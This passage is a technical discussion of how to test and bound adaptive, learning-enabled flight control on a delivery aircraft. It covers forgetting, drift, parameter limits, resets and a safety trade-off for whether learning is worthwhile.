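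*Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Ganeriwala, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that learns when a pilot wants a warning about an unreliable position sensor. The researchers tested it in the X-Plane flight simulator. The system always warns about large errors and never about small ones, so learning affects only the two levels of error in between. The researchers used formal methods to check requirements of this kind, and found that if the pilot didn't respond to a warning, the system could keep using a bad sensor although a good one was available. They then let the system switch sensors by itself after five seconds without a response, provided the error is within a safety threshold.

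### Varying what the aircraft has learned

A test plan for the wind compensation needs the usual range of weather and obstacles, but it also has to vary the aircraft's past. These are possible levels for a first set of tests:

| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Weather that produced the starting state | Calm, gusty, mixed |
| Hours since reset | 10, 50, 200 |
| Order of conditions during the test | Calm then gusty, gusty then calm |
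| Injected fault | None, biased motion sensor, late data, weak motor |

That makes 72 combinations. Twelve well-chosen test sessions can include every pair of levels at least once. The team can run all 72 combinations in the simulator, where 200 hours of learning can take less time than in flight.

The order of conditions can matter more than the total time spent in each. Suppose each flight moves an aircraft's gust compensation 20% of the way towards the best setting for that day's air. The best setting cancels 40% of a gust in calm air and all of it in gusty air. An aircraft that starts at 70% and makes ten gusty flights followed by ten calm ones ends up cancelling 46% of a gust. If it makes the calm flights first, it ends at 94%. The total number of flights in each condition would be the same in both cases.

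### Testing saved states for forgetting and drift

The team should save the learned state at regular intervals and run the same set of tests on each saved copy, with learning switched off so that the tests don't change it. Most of these tests can run in the simulator or on the bench, with a few on the range. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes similarly took the weights recorded at the end of a formation flight, held them constant in a mathematical model and used the model to analyse the aircraft's response. Repeating the tests throughout the aircraft's service life comes close to the recurrent certification that the FAA has suggested for learning systems.

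Forgetting means the aircraft gets worse in a condition it hasn't met recently. The team measures it by subtracting the current score in each condition from the best score that any earlier saved state achieved in that condition. The test set must therefore include gusts even in a month when the aircraft meets none. A drop in one condition should count against the update rule, even if the average score has improved.

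Drift means that the parameters keep changing even though the conditions haven't. It can be too slow for a short test to detect. Suppose sensor noise adds a random step of 0.00001 to a parameter at each of 50 updates a second, and nothing pulls it back. After an hour, the parameter has typically moved by 0.004, which a tester might ignore. After 200 hours, it has typically moved by 0.06. That may be tolerable if the parameter is the fraction of a gust that the aircraft cancels, but the simulation should run for as long as the aircraft will go without a reset.

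A steady change can also be a symptom of a fault elsewhere. NASA reported that X-15 pilots generally didn't notice failed electronic components, partly because the gain adjusted to compensate. On the delivery aircraft, similar compensation could hide motor wear until the aircraft had no spare thrust. The team should therefore treat an unexplained trend in a parameter as a maintenance warning, even if the aircraft is flying well.

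### False data, limits and resets

Testers should use misleading data that is plausible, because the input checks will reject absurd readings. For the ten-minute motion-sensor fault suggested for the build-up, they should measure how far the parameters move, how the aircraft flies in its worst state, and how many flights it takes to recover. If it never recovers, a brief sensor fault could cause an accident weeks later.

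Limiting how fast and how far a parameter can change makes the worst case easier to bound. Suppose each update can move a parameter by at most 0.0001, and the parameter can never be more than 0.3 from its factory value. At 50 updates a second, even completely false data would take at least a minute to push the parameter from its factory value to the limit, which gives a monitor time to react. The same rule would prevent the aircraft from adapting to a broken propeller within a second, so the team has to choose which danger the limit is meant to address.

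The team then needs to test the limits. Twenty-three weights like those on the F-15, each at its highest or lowest permitted value, give about 8.4 million combinations. A simulator that completes 100 runs a second could try each one once in about 23 hours. Five hundred parameters have far too many combinations to try, and the worst one may not lie at the extremes. Limiting the output is simpler, for example by allowing the compensation to tilt the aircraft by at most 5 degrees. The team can then inject errors of up to 5 degrees in any direction and check that the rest of the flight controller can correct for them, whatever the parameters are.

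An instant reset in a strong wind would jolt the aircraft if the learned state calls for a tilt of 8 degrees and the factory state for 3. The team should test resets during gusts, turns and landings, and the software may need to blend the two commands over a second or two.

Restoring a saved state is safe only if it was saved before the fault began. If a sensor began giving false readings on Tuesday and someone noticed on Friday, Thursday's copy is no use. The aircraft should therefore keep several copies, and each must include everything that affects later learning, such as filters and running averages. Learning should also stay off until someone has found the cause, because the restored aircraft could otherwise relearn the error from the same false data.

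### Comparing learning with the alternatives

To judge whether learning helps, the team should fly the aircraft with learning on, with the learned state frozen, and with a conventional controller that never learned. Comparing the learning and frozen flights measures the benefit of continuing to adapt, while comparing the frozen and conventional flights measures the benefit of what the aircraft had already learned.

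Because the wind changes, the comparison is fair only if all three fly the same routes within an hour or so, in random order. The team should restore the same saved state before each learning flight and repeat the comparison with several saved states. A controller frozen after a calm week will look poor if the team tests it only in gusts.

The conventional controller must also be good. Miller, in *Nonlinear Dynamic Inversion Baseline Control Law*, reports flight tests of the F/A-18 controller that NASA used as the baseline for its adaptive experiments. The aircraft handled well throughout the tested range, apart from some notable deficiencies. Without such tests, a team might credit learning with an improvement that a better conventional controller would also have provided.

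### When adaptation is worth the risk

The strongest argument for adaptation is that an aircraft may suffer damage that nobody can predict. A frozen controller can't be ready for every combination of a broken propeller, a shifted parcel and an unusual wind. The F-15 and F/A-18 tests support this argument, although engineers chose the failures in advance and simulated them in software.

The case for freezing rests on ordinary flying, where the aircraft spends nearly all its time. Learning may add little there, and it adds a way to fail. If damage occurs at rate $\lambda_d$, the aircraft survives it with probability $s_1$ with learning and $s_0$ without, and learning itself causes failures at rate $\lambda_u$, then learning improves safety only if

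$$\lambda_d\,(s_1-s_0)>\lambda_u$$

Suppose a propeller breaks once in 5,000 hours, and learning raises the chance of a safe landing from 50% to 80%. Learning then prevents one loss of control in about 16,700 hours. It is worthwhile only if it causes losses of control less often than that.

Measuring the benefit of learning takes far less flying than measuring the risk it adds. About 40 flights with each controller, with simulated damage and a safety pilot, would usually reveal an improvement from 50% to 80%. Ruling out a rate of one learning-related failure per 16,700 hours takes about 50,000 failure-free hours, spread over the learned states the aircraft will have in service. A team can therefore report a clear benefit long before it knows whether learning makes the aircraft safer overall.

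Bounding the adaptation reduces what the team has to prove. The team could allow the compensation to act only when the error is larger than normal, as on the F-15, and have the controller return to the conventional design afterwards, as the rocket controller does. Limiting the compensation's output would keep any mistake small enough for the rest of the flight controller to handle.

The most useful limit on the delivery aircraft's learning is a reset before every take-off. Yesterday's wind is a poor guide to today's, so the wind compensation would lose little. A 3,000-hour trial of 15-minute flights would then include 12,000 repetitions of the same learning procedure, although flights on the same day would still share the weather. Engineers could use the recorded data to improve the starting parameters and release them as a new version, tested in the same way as the obstacle detector. The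 reset would also erase what the aircraft had learned about a worn motor, but it is safer for the maintenance crew to replace the motor than for the software to compensate for it.
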